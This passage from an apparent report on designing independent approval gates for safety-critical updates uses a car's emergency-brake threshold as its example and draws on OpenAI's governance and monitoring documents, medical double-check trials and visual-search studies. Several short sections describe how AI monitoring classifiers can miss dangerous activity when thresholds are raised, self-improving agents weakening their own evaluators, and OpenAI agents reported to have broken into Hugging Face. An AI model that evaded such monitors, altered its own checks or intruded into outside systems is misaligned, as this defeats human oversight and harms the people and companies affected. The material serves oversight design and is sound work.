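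This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible, and that person can weigh considerations that safety specialists might neglect. But only the board can check a chief executive who overrules the group, and it must learn of the disagreement in time. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so an overruling would be hard to keep entirely secret.

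The 2025 framework may not describe all of current practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still refers to it for deployment decisions, but in August the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the 2025 framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The company had also introduced safety cases, and it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open whether the group sees all of them.

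An advisory group also needs staff to produce the evidence it reviews. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is correct, a manufacturer could weaken its gate by reassigning the test engineers who supply independent results, even if the gate owner stays in place.

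### The threshold of a safeguard

Approving the release of an AI model is only an analogy for approving a brake setting, because a general-purpose model has no single action to time well or badly, and much of the harm it might do depends on what its users want. A closer parallel is approving a safeguard classifier, a program that monitors a model and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The classifier acts automatically to limit harm, and its threshold trades missed dangers against false alarms.

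In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that works in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The investigators examine what the model did and any available reasoning, and serious cases go to human staff. The classifiers' threshold limits how much the whole system can catch. If the classifiers flag 90% of dangerous activity and the investigators recognise 90% of what reaches them, the system catches 81%. If engineers raise the threshold so that the classifiers flag only 80%, the system catches 72%, and even perfect investigators could not raise that above 80%.

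Engineers have a reason to raise the monitoring threshold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and a higher threshold would send fewer cases to the expensive stages. Engineers would see the saving at once but might never learn of the additional misses. The engineers who want to raise the brake's threshold are in the same position, because drivers complain about needless stops but rarely know about a collision the brake would have missed.

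Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's staff are to identify a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a minimum level of effectiveness for it. A significant change in deployment conditions goes back to review if it makes the existing Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applicable. On that wording, a large increase in a classifier's threshold might need a new review and a small one might not. If the team that runs the classifier decides which increases are large enough to need review, a series of small increases could escape review. In its August post, OpenAI explains what staff do after an alert, but not who approves a change to the level that triggers one.

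### Assessors from outside

A company can also bring in outside reviewers. Three developers' policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The promises became more specific in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like that of its employees and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI then committed to outside evaluation of its safety cases for training, internal use and public release, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

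On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an approver's.

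The terms are narrower than the September pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not cleared in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams and may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

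Some of these critics have their own quarrels with OpenAI. The parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued it, and it had recently fired Tomek Korbak, the safety researcher who called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". But Mowshowitz, who welcomed the programme and thought the assessors credible, also concluded that it falls short of the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

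Assessors who may publish but cannot stop a release work more like auditors than approvers. Their influence depends on what they may tell the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may redact confidential information from the team's findings before they are published. The brake's manufacturer could adopt the same right internally by having each reviewer state in the approval which recordings, staff and test logs they requested but did not get.

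### Who sets the brake's criteria and holds its test data

The brake manufacturer can avoid Waymo's double role by giving the two tasks to different people. A braking specialist in the gate owner's office could draft the targets for 0.80. The learning engineers would comment on whether each target is measurable and attainable, and the gate owner would finalize it before anyone tests the new version. The test engineers would then report the results. With only a handful of braking specialists, the manufacturer may be unable to staff this arrangement. If so, it can copy Waymo and require someone else to approve each target.

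The gate owner should also keep a set of track scenarios and recordings that the learning engineers never see. When the learning engineers submit a new version, the test engineers run it on this set and send back a short summary. The learning engineers will want a list of failed scenarios, since that is the quickest guide to fixing a fault, but a gate owner who shares the list then has to replace every scenario on it.

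Even a sealed test covers only the version that the proposers choose to submit. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help produce their own updates, offers a way to measure the effect of that choice: subtract the average risk of all the candidates from the risk of those that the selection favours. Suppose the learning engineers tried four thresholds with miss rates of 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%, and submitted the last because it produced the fewest needless stops. Its miss rate is 0.2 percentage points above the 0.3% average, and that difference is the effect of their selection. The gate owner can calculate this only if the engineers keep the rejected versions and somebody tests all four under the same conditions.

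### Who can refuse, and who can overrule

A refusal by the brake's gate owner should stand unless a named superior, such as the chief executive, overrules it in writing and sends the reasons to the board before the release. Unlike OpenAI's published rule, this would not let leadership leave the reviewer out, though leadership could still overrule the reviewer. The requirement adds little work when the reviewer and the superior agree, and when they disagree, the board learns of it in time to intervene.

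A gate owner who shares a manager with the proposers has reason to fear using the veto, which makes it less useful. Reporting to the chief executive is better but still leaves the gate owner exposed to pressure near a launch. A board committee could appoint the gate owner for several years, set the gate owner's budget separately from the product budget, and require its own consent for a dismissal. One-year terms like those of OpenAI's advisers bring in fresh people, but an adviser who hopes for another year depends on the goodwill of the person they advise.

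### Enforcing the rule in software

The manufacturer can enforce the written rule with a digital signature, since the rule alone doesn't stop an engineer who has access to the file from changing it. The release tool computes a short code from the approved file, and the code changes if anything in the file changes. The gate owner signs the code with a secret key, and every car checks the signature before it installs the file. If somebody later edits 0.80 to 0.82, the signature no longer matches and the car rejects the update.

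The signature shows that the gate owner approved this exact file, but not that the test engineers tested it. Their report should therefore carry the same code, and the tool should reject a signature when the two codes differ. Using an important key should also require more than one person. OpenAI lists approval by several parties and detailed logging among its protections for access to the files that contain its unreleased models. That control guards against theft rather than unsafe releases, but requiring several approvals would also prevent someone with a single stolen password from changing the brakes of a whole fleet.

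### Emergencies

Urgent decisions need a default for when nobody is sure. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. For release decisions, OpenAI's 2025 framework has a fast track on which the advisory group still reviews urgent reports, but more quickly.

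Shutting the system off is harder to choose as a default for an emergency brake than for a taxi service. Waymo can suspend its service and park the taxis, but if a manufacturer switched off the brake, people would keep driving with less protection. The nearest equivalent to suspending service is the rollback to 0.70, which is the wrong choice if the defect is in 0.70 itself.

For an urgent repair that nobody has approved yet, the manufacturer could let the on-call reviewer and a field-safety analyst jointly approve it after a short set of tests. Their approval would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the gate owner confirmed it. The gate owner should count how often teams use this route. If a third of all updates arrive as emergencies, the ordinary review is too slow or the proposers are using the emergency route to avoid it.

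### Who approves changes to the gate

Suppose 0.80 fails a scenario in which a child runs out from behind a parked van, and the learning engineers propose dropping the scenario because the dummy moves unrealistically fast. They may be right, but if they can drop scenarios without anyone else's approval, they can effectively approve 0.80 themselves by removing every scenario it fails.

Gong and colleagues treat changes to evaluators or update procedures as a separate and more serious kind of change. In their example, a coding agent that keeps one unsafe shortcut harms the later tasks that use it, but an agent that changes the procedure for admitting shortcuts affects every later admission. They conclude that such changes need approval from an authority that the proposed update "cannot itself modify or replace". They argue for this principle in a survey and did not test it, and they discuss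 only software that changes itself. The principle also applies to human teams, because they too can gain from weakening the test that restrains them.

OpenAI's documents partly separate proposers from approvers. An advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore change the rules for the chief executive's own release decisions, though the board can reverse the change. The advisory group, the general counsel and executive leadership are among those who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to two boards for oversight. OpenAI promises to publish these changes, with reasons, within 30 days of the update, so outsiders may first learn of a looser rule after the company has begun to use it.

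Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's. Setting these conditions in advance is useful because nobody yet knows which release will need the exception. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met.

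Waymo introduces new criteria gradually. A new method first supplies information without counting towards the decision, and it joins the formal review only after several departments have commented on it. The brake's manufacturer could do the same with a revised child scenario by running it beside the old one for a few releases.

Running both versions also guards against a misleading comparison. Gong and colleagues recommend scoring saved versions of a system under both the old and the new evaluator, to tell whether the system changed or the test did. Suppose 0.70 avoided 96 of 100 collisions in the old scenarios and 0.80 avoids 97 of 100 in the revised ones, so the update looks slightly better. If the test engineers then run 0.70 through the revised scenarios and it avoids 99, they learn that the revised scenarios are easier and that 0.80 is worse.

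For the brake, the board committee could approve changes to the criteria, the list of key holders and the emergency route, with each change applying only to proposals submitted afterwards. The learning engineers could still ask for a more realistic dummy, but 0.80 would have to be tested with the old one or wait. Within the company, the full board has the final say over changes to the committee's powers, and beyond it only a regulator, a court or the shareholders can intervene.

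### Whether a distant approver understands enough

One objection to all such arrangements is that making approvers more independent may also leave them less informed, because the people who know most about the brake are the ones who built it. A board committee that sees a twenty-page summary once a month cannot tell a good labelling rule from a bad one. It may approve any update presented with convincing charts, or delay a sound one because its members don't understand it. Surveys of software teams by the research programme DORA give this objection some support.

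Reviewers from outside a company can have too little time with the evidence, as happened in the investigation of OpenAI's most serious recent accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit, who knew the subject well, investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

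An approver's reporting line determines who can reward or punish them, and their access determines what they can find out. A company can change one without changing the other. Waymo's safety-case team did not develop the methods it examines, but the owners of those methods correct the team's descriptions of them, and senior leaders can question the technical experts directly. METR similarly says that outside assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

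The brake's manufacturer could therefore employ a braking engineer who works for the gate owner but spends two days a week with the fleet-data team, watching recordings and attending the meetings where analysts argue over labels. She would know why the team counts a pedestrian who stepped back as a false alarm, and the team's manager would have no say over her pay. She might still come to share the team's assumptions. The gate owner can reduce this risk by moving her to another product every few years and by giving her data of her own, such as results from track tests she designs before seeing the team's results.

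## Experiments on whether a second person catches errors

A reviewer who has the right manager, full access and her own test data can still overlook what is wrong with an update. Records from real approval gates seldom show how often this happens, because nobody has a list of the errors that got through. Experimenters instead plant a known number of errors and measure the share that a checker finds. Most participants have been nurses checking drugs or students searching images, and these tasks are quicker and more repetitive than reviewing a learned calibration.

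### One checker or two

Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, gave 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses a simulated patient to treat. The researchers had planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial. They randomly assigned 22 pairs to a drug that needed a check by one nurse and 21 pairs to a drug that hospital policy required two nurses to check.

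Two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%) noticed the wrong dose, against seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%). The odds ratio was 5.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 27.74, so the data are only just compatible with no benefit. For the wrong vial, the rates were 54% with single checking and 100% with double checking, with an odds ratio of 19.9 and an interval from 1.0 to 408.5. These figures match 7 of 13 pairs against 11 of 11, so the 100% rate probably comes from only eleven pairs. Eleven catches in a row are compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%, by the calculation used earlier for the brake's clean record.

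Anyone who reads the label can see that a vial is wrong, but to find a wrong dose, a nurse has to redo the calculation from the patient's weight. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs did not find the wrong dose. A gate has both kinds of error. A second person will probably notice that the file awaiting signature has a different version number from the file in the test report, but may well miss that the threshold of 0.80 came from badly labelled recordings, because finding that error means redoing part of the work.

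In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of studies up to October 2018, Koyama and colleagues point out a flaw in the trial. The single-checked drug was midazolam, a sedative, and the double-checked drug was insulin. Nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy requires, so the drug may account for some of the difference. However, four of the single-checking pairs chose to double-check anyway, which would have reduced the difference.

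A larger trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, avoided this problem by having the same nurses do both single and double checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, with the order of the conditions and the sets of drugs randomised. In the independent double check, each nurse separately verified the drug, the dose and other details. The simulations contained 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses caught 66.3% of errors when one of them checked (95% interval 60.9 to 71.4) and 77.7% when two did (72.9 to 81.9). The second check added about five minutes per set of drugs.

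If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would have caught 88.6%. The observed 77.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 in the model of correlated misses described earlier. Part of the shortfall may instead come from nurses checking less carefully because a colleague was checking too. The trial found signs of this, mainly among nurses with less than five years' experience, who detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a double check.

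These less experienced nurses caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs. Their lower score alone left them more room to improve, and a comparison of subgroups is weaker evidence than the trial's main result. Still, a manufacturer that adds a junior engineer's signature to a senior one's may not catch more errors.

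Catch rates in other simulations vary too widely for a gate owner to adopt a single figure from them. *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, cites a 2001 experiment in which Grasha and colleagues planted artificial errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Independent checkers caught 95% of them, regardless of workload. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes teams treating a simulated child in an emergency. Twenty-nine drug errors had already occurred when the nurses reached their double check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong. These errors arose naturally and under severe time pressure, so the nurses' checks resemble emergency approvals more than ordinary ones.

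Staff may also skip a required check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation from December 2025 with planted errors and hazards, staff were supposed to double-check seven items before giving an opioid. The median participant checked one. Participants checked the dose most often, but only 48% did so. Only 55% noticed an allergy in the patient's record, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband differed from the one on the computer.

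Researchers cannot plant errors so freely in randomised trials with real patients, and the results depend on how they find the errors that occur. Koyama's review describes a 1992 trial in which hospital wards for older patients switched between single and double checking over 46 weeks. In 129,234 drug administrations, the recorded error rate was 2.98 per thousand with one checker and 2.12 with two. The researchers learned of some types of error only if staff chose to report them. A later trial with insulin counted errors from anonymous self-reports when two nurses checked but from patients' charts when one did, which favours the double check. Even so, the apparent benefit of double checking was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many injections.

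Discussing a case may work better than verifying its details. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes a planned trial in which emergency doctors would regularly review each other's patients. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018) summarise the results in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*. They report significantly fewer adverse events, mostly because near misses fell. A doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to a colleague is much like a proposer who has to defend a labelling rule. But the trial did not establish what share of errors the second doctor caught.

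### Relying on the other checker

The nurses' reduced effort in pairs is the social shirking that Sagan described, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) studied it among people supervising automation. Participants cross-checked an automated process either alone or as one of two people responsible for it. Those who shared the job checked the automation significantly less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller among pairs who expected the experimenters to track each person's performance and report it back afterwards.

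*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two follow-up experiments. Participants who shared the monitoring with a partner each cross-checked fewer of the automation's decisions than those who worked alone, and the two partners together did not check significantly more than one person did. When partners expected individual feedback, the advantage of a second person returned.

In the brake model, two reviewers whose catch rates fell from 60% to 45% because they shirked still did better than one careful reviewer, unless they also tended to miss the same updates. People who watch the same display at the same time probably do overlook the same things. Gate reviewers usually work one after the other, on documents that don't change, so this result applies only loosely to them.

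*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) examined checks performed one after another. The task imitated reading mammograms. Participants searched blurred, noisy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. The 320 images contained 36 targets, and 90% of the images contained none. A coloured frame appeared when participants took too long, but they could keep searching.

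In the first experiment, 60 participants either worked alone or believed that they were the first or second inspector in a team. The second inspector did not see the first one's findings, an arrangement known as blinded checking. Those who believed they were in a team did not measurably reduce their effort. Inspectors working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs, whose results Cymek combined afterwards, found 71%. This is close to the 73% or so that the separate scores of the first and second inspectors would predict if their misses were independent. The members of a pair were strangers who had never communicated, and the connection between their computers was fictitious, so they were more independent than two engineers at the same company can be.

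The pairs also spent almost twice as long on each image, 15.3 seconds against 8.0. Cymek did not test single inspectors who checked the images twice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a second person rather than a second look. ISMP reports that people are better at finding others' errors than their own, but that rechecking one's own work hours or days later has also proved useful. A small team without an outside reviewer could at least recheck its own work after a delay.

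In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine unmarked targets in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds of first inspectors, but only slightly less than the 7.6 seconds of people working alone. They found an average of 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, compared with 3.21 for people working alone. With 57 participants in three groups, a difference that small is weak evidence for or against an effect on detection. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone.

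Cymek therefore saw no clear advantage in either showing or hiding the first inspector's findings. Hiding them had a clearer advantage in her earlier experiments with Manzey, where participants checked the quality of chemicals while handling two other tasks. Those who saw the results of a very reliable colleague checked much less and missed more defects, while those who did not see them kept up their effort. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain the difference between the studies. Hiding a colleague's verdict might therefore help a gate owner most when the reviewer is busy with other releases.

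The colleague's reliability also matters. Cymek describes a document-checking experiment in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Similarly, if the learning engineers have submitted twenty sound updates in a row, the reviewer has good reason to trust them but may be tempted to skim the next one.

### Looking without seeing

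A checker may rely on a machine in the same way. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had actually placed the marks themselves. The marks were all correct in the first three blocks of 80 pictures, but in the fourth the researchers left five defects unmarked.

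Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered around nine tenths of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said afterwards that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result.

To search a board, a student moves the sharp area across it and decides whether each spot is a defect. The software recorded only the movement. A student who has watched the robot find everything for three blocks can keep sweeping the board at the usual pace while paying less attention to each spot, and the recorded time will not change. Cymek and colleagues compare this to studies in which pilots looked at a display but did not take in what it meant. They inferred the lapse of attention from the missed defects, and suggest that later studies measure it by recording brain activity.

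The evidence is suggestive but thin. It comes from five defects per person, and the students had no responsibility for a real product. The published p-value of 0.029 also appears to be from a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.067 (Z = −1.83).

A company's release tool may log that the approver opened every file in the evidence package and spent forty minutes on it, but this shows only that the approver went through the files. When the company supervises its reviewers, a better sign of attention is something the approver could write only after understanding the material, such as a count of the test events that peaked between 0.70 and 0.80.

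The rarity of defects that the robot missed could also explain the circuit-board result. Students who followed the robot encountered no unmarked defects during the first three blocks, so such defects were very rare, and people are bad at finding rare things even when nobody has checked before them.

### When bad updates are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned to give up sooner because nearly all the pictures had no tool in them.

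Wolfe and colleagues repeated the finding in a series of experiments in their 2007 paper, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. They concluded that searchers had started to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, and had not become worse at telling one from a harmless object.

We can calculate the same shift for the brake's reviewer. Suppose she forms an overall impression of how dangerous each update looks, which averages two standard deviations higher for unsafe updates than for safe ones, and she holds every update above a cut-off. If half of all updates were unsafe, she would make the fewest mistakes with a cut-off midway between the two averages. She would then miss 16% of unsafe updates and wrongly hold 16% of safe ones.

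In the earlier model, only 5% of updates are unsafe, so there are 19 safe updates for each unsafe one. The cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes is now higher by ln(19)/2, or about 1.5 standard deviations. With this cut-off, the approver wrongly holds fewer than 1% of safe updates but misses 68% of unsafe ones. She is still right about 96% of the time because most updates are safe.

However, minimizing the number of mistakes is the wrong aim, because some cost more than others. In the earlier example, an unsafe update caused €4 million of harm, while a wrongful hold added ten weeks of delay at €20,000 a week, or €200,000. A miss therefore costs 20 times as much as a wrongful hold, which almost exactly offsets the 19 to 1 odds. The cut-off should stay near the middle, even though this means holding about one safe update in six. Few reviewers will keep to this cut-off unprompted, because engineers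 complain about a wrongful hold the same afternoon, whereas a missed fault may take months to surface or never be traced to the review.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily reading. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. No patients were waiting for results in the later session, which may also have changed how the radiologists judged. Of the experiments on rarity, this one is the most similar to a gate because trained people were doing their real job, although a radiologist reads far more images in a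 week than a gate owner reads evidence packages in a year.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared when people could take back their last answer. Some of those misses had happened because people pressed the usual key out of habit, an error that seems unlikely when someone is approving a brake update. Later work with harder images found that people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. In the 2007 series by Wolfe and colleagues, several attempts to make searchers more cautious failed, but a short period of practice with common targets and feedback after each picture worked. The searchers kept the better cut-off for a while after targets became rare again.

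According to Cymek, airport X-ray machines similarly insert fake threats into images of passengers' bags so that screeners encounter threats more often. If the 50 unsafe proposals suggested earlier for measuring correlated misses were mixed with a hundred real proposals, five of them unsafe, the unsafe share at a gate would rise from 5% to 37%. Reviewers may well become more alert, but their catch rate during the exercise will then overstate what they catch in an ordinary month. To measure the ordinary rate, the gate owner should plant a faulty proposal only now and then, as Evans and colleagues did with cancer cases. A concentrated session with immediate feedback is better for improving reviewers' ability to catch faults.

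### Telling the reviewer what to look for

The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from changing a checklist. White and colleagues (2010), whose simulation ISMP summarises, tested whether a nurse doing the second check would notice that a drug was meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors when the checklist had no prompt to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. Specific, step-by-step instructions worked better than general reminders, and nurses found the list easier to use when it followed the order of their work.

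The result concerns a single kind of error that the checklist explicitly named, so the prompt's benefit is unsurprising. It is not evidence about errors that nobody thought to list. ISMP warns that detailed checklists should not replace thinking, and suggests adding questions such as whether the drug suits the patient's diagnosis.

Software engineers have tested whether narrow instructions make reviewers miss other faults. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, gave 48 graduate students specifications that contained known faults. Some students read as they saw fit, some used a general checklist, and some followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. The students with a specific procedure detected about 35% more faults. They found more of the faults that their procedure targeted and no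 fewer of the others. Students with the general checklist did no better than those who read as they saw fit. Meetings at which reviewers pooled their results produced no net gain, because teams lost about as many individual findings as they added new ones. The participants were students reading short documents, and other groups have repeated the experiment with mixed results.

Still, reading a specification for faults resembles reviewing an evidence package more than searching for a letter does, because both require the reader to notice what is missing. For the brake, an approver could answer yes to a general question such as "Is the test coverage adequate?" without checking the tests. Under a more specific procedure, she would list every track test in which the estimate peaked between 0.70 and 0.80 and write down the closing speed in each. If the list is empty, she has found the gap described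 earlier without needing unusual insight. Another reviewer could check the labels by watching thirty recordings of supposedly needless braking and judging each before looking up the analyst's label.

### Reviewing work that AI has written or checked

AI models will increasingly review the evidence package for a learned calibration before a human reviewer does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked 29 professional developers to review programs containing planted defects, with and without an automatically generated review as a starting point. Developers who were given the automated review accepted most of the issues it raised and concentrated on the code it flagged instead of searching the rest. They reported more minor problems than developers who worked unaided, but did not report a greater number of serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more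 confident.

This resembles the circuit board experiment, where red marks drew attention to what the robot had found and perhaps away from what it had missed. The code experiment is closer to an approval gate because its participants were professionals judging a technical product. But defects in a calibration usually aren't visible the way defects in a program's text are. A reviewer who gets only a number, 0.80, has to look for the fault in the data and tests behind it.

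An AI reviewer can also catch more errors than a human one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that a language model had written. A model trained to criticise code caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review it. People who worked with the model's criticisms caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer problems that did not exist. So the people helped mostly by discarding false alarms. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a company has a strong case for running one over every evidence package. If the approver records her own findings before she opens the model's, the model can't influence them, and the gate owner can see what each of them missed.

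### Choosing features for a gate

For a manufacturer with limited time, specific instructions are the first thing to add. They take little time, and the experiments with nurses and students both found sizeable gains. Somebody has to keep the instructions up to date, ideally by adding a step whenever a fault gets past the gate. Individual feedback comes next. Two experiments from Manzey's group found that expecting such feedback restores at least part of the effort people withhold when they share a task. Each reviewer should sign a separate verdict, because a gate that records only a joint verdict can't provide individual feedback.

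Planted faults make that feedback possible, and without them a gate owner can hardly know the catch rate. They may also keep people alert in a review that takes days, but that is an extrapolation from searches that take seconds. A planted proposal that escaped into the fleet would be a real unsafe update, so the release tool should be unable to sign it.

The evidence that it helps to judge before seeing someone else's conclusion is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. It helped in the busy chemical task but made no clear difference to detection in the image search. Cymek also cites a study of mammogram readers in which hiding the first diagnosis marginally improved detection and slightly increased false alarms. The practice is still worth adopting where it has little downside, as when a colleague's verdict is hidden. Hiding the proposer's reasoning, however, would deprive the reviewer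 of information she needs. A sensible compromise is to give her the raw test results first, ask for a provisional judgement, and only then hand over the summary.

None of these experiments varied whom the checker reported to, who set her pay, or whether she could refuse a release. They also did not test rotating reviewers between products or letting a board committee appoint them. A two-hour session with volunteers could hardly recreate the pressure of a late launch, so evidence for these arrangements has to come from organisations where people had something to lose by refusing.

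## Field records of reviews and checks

Hospitals, power companies and banks check work under real deadlines, and some publish what they find. Most count either the errors a check caught or the errors it missed, but not both, so readers can seldom calculate the share caught from their records. Almost none of these records concern learned settings. The closest come from hospitals, where outside auditors remeasure the calibration of radiotherapy machines.

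### Machine calibrations audited by post

A radiotherapy machine aims beams of X-rays or electrons at a tumour. Hospital physicists calibrate each beam by measuring the dose it delivers under standard conditions. If the calibration is 6% off, every patient treated with that beam receives a dose 6% too high or too low. The calibration resembles a brake's threshold because one wrong value affects everyone the machine serves, although the machine is not a safety-critical controller, since its purpose is treatment.

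*Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* describes the largest postal audit, run from Houston, which monitored more than 1,800 institutions by early 2012. Each year the auditors send every institution small acrylic blocks containing dosimeters, which record the radiation they receive. Hospital staff expose the blocks and return them with a stated dose, which the auditors compare with their own reading. The auditors work for a different organisation and use their own instruments and laboratory, so they have much of the independence a gate owner would want, although hospital staff still expose the dosimeters.

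*Remote beam output audits* (Kry, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) compiles 210,167 results from four auditing organisations, most of them going back to 2010. In 1,323 cases (0.63%), the measured dose differed from the stated one by more than the 5% tolerance. The rate ranged from zero in the Australian audits to 1.6% in those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits hospitals in low- and middle-income countries.

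A hospital has many beams, so the rate per hospital is higher than the rate per beam. In the Houston programme, now called IROC, 4.5% of institutions had at least one beam out of tolerance in an average year, and 19% had one at some point in about eight years. If failures had occurred at random across institutions each year, about 31% would have had one in eight years. Some hospitals therefore probably failed repeatedly, although uneven participation could also explain part of the difference.

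An out-of-tolerance result can occur even when the calibration is correct. Kry and colleagues estimate that measurement noise alone would produce about 50 such results. Hospital staff also make mistakes when they expose the dosimeters, and most hospitals never told the auditors what had caused the discrepancy. The researchers could document a calibration error in detail at only 29 institutions, where it affected 93 beams. Seven of the 29 errors exceeded 8%.

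The audit is more likely to catch larger errors. Because some auditors round their results, Kry and colleagues counted a result as out of tolerance only when it was at least about 5.5% too high or too low. The audit's noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5%. If the noise is normally distributed, a single audit will flag a beam that is 8% off about 95% of the time, one that is 6% off about 63%, and one that is 4% off about 16%.

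Repeated audits can reveal the smaller errors. Averaging four years of results reduces the noise to about 0.75% if each year's noise is independent, so a beam that always reads 4% high stands out. Auditors found eight of the 29 confirmed errors even though no result exceeded the tolerance, because a reading lay at its edge or a beam read consistently high or low. The brake's gate owner could keep the full scores of approved updates and look for the same pattern. Five thresholds in a row that barely pass the same track test are worth investigating.

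### How wrong calibrations got into use

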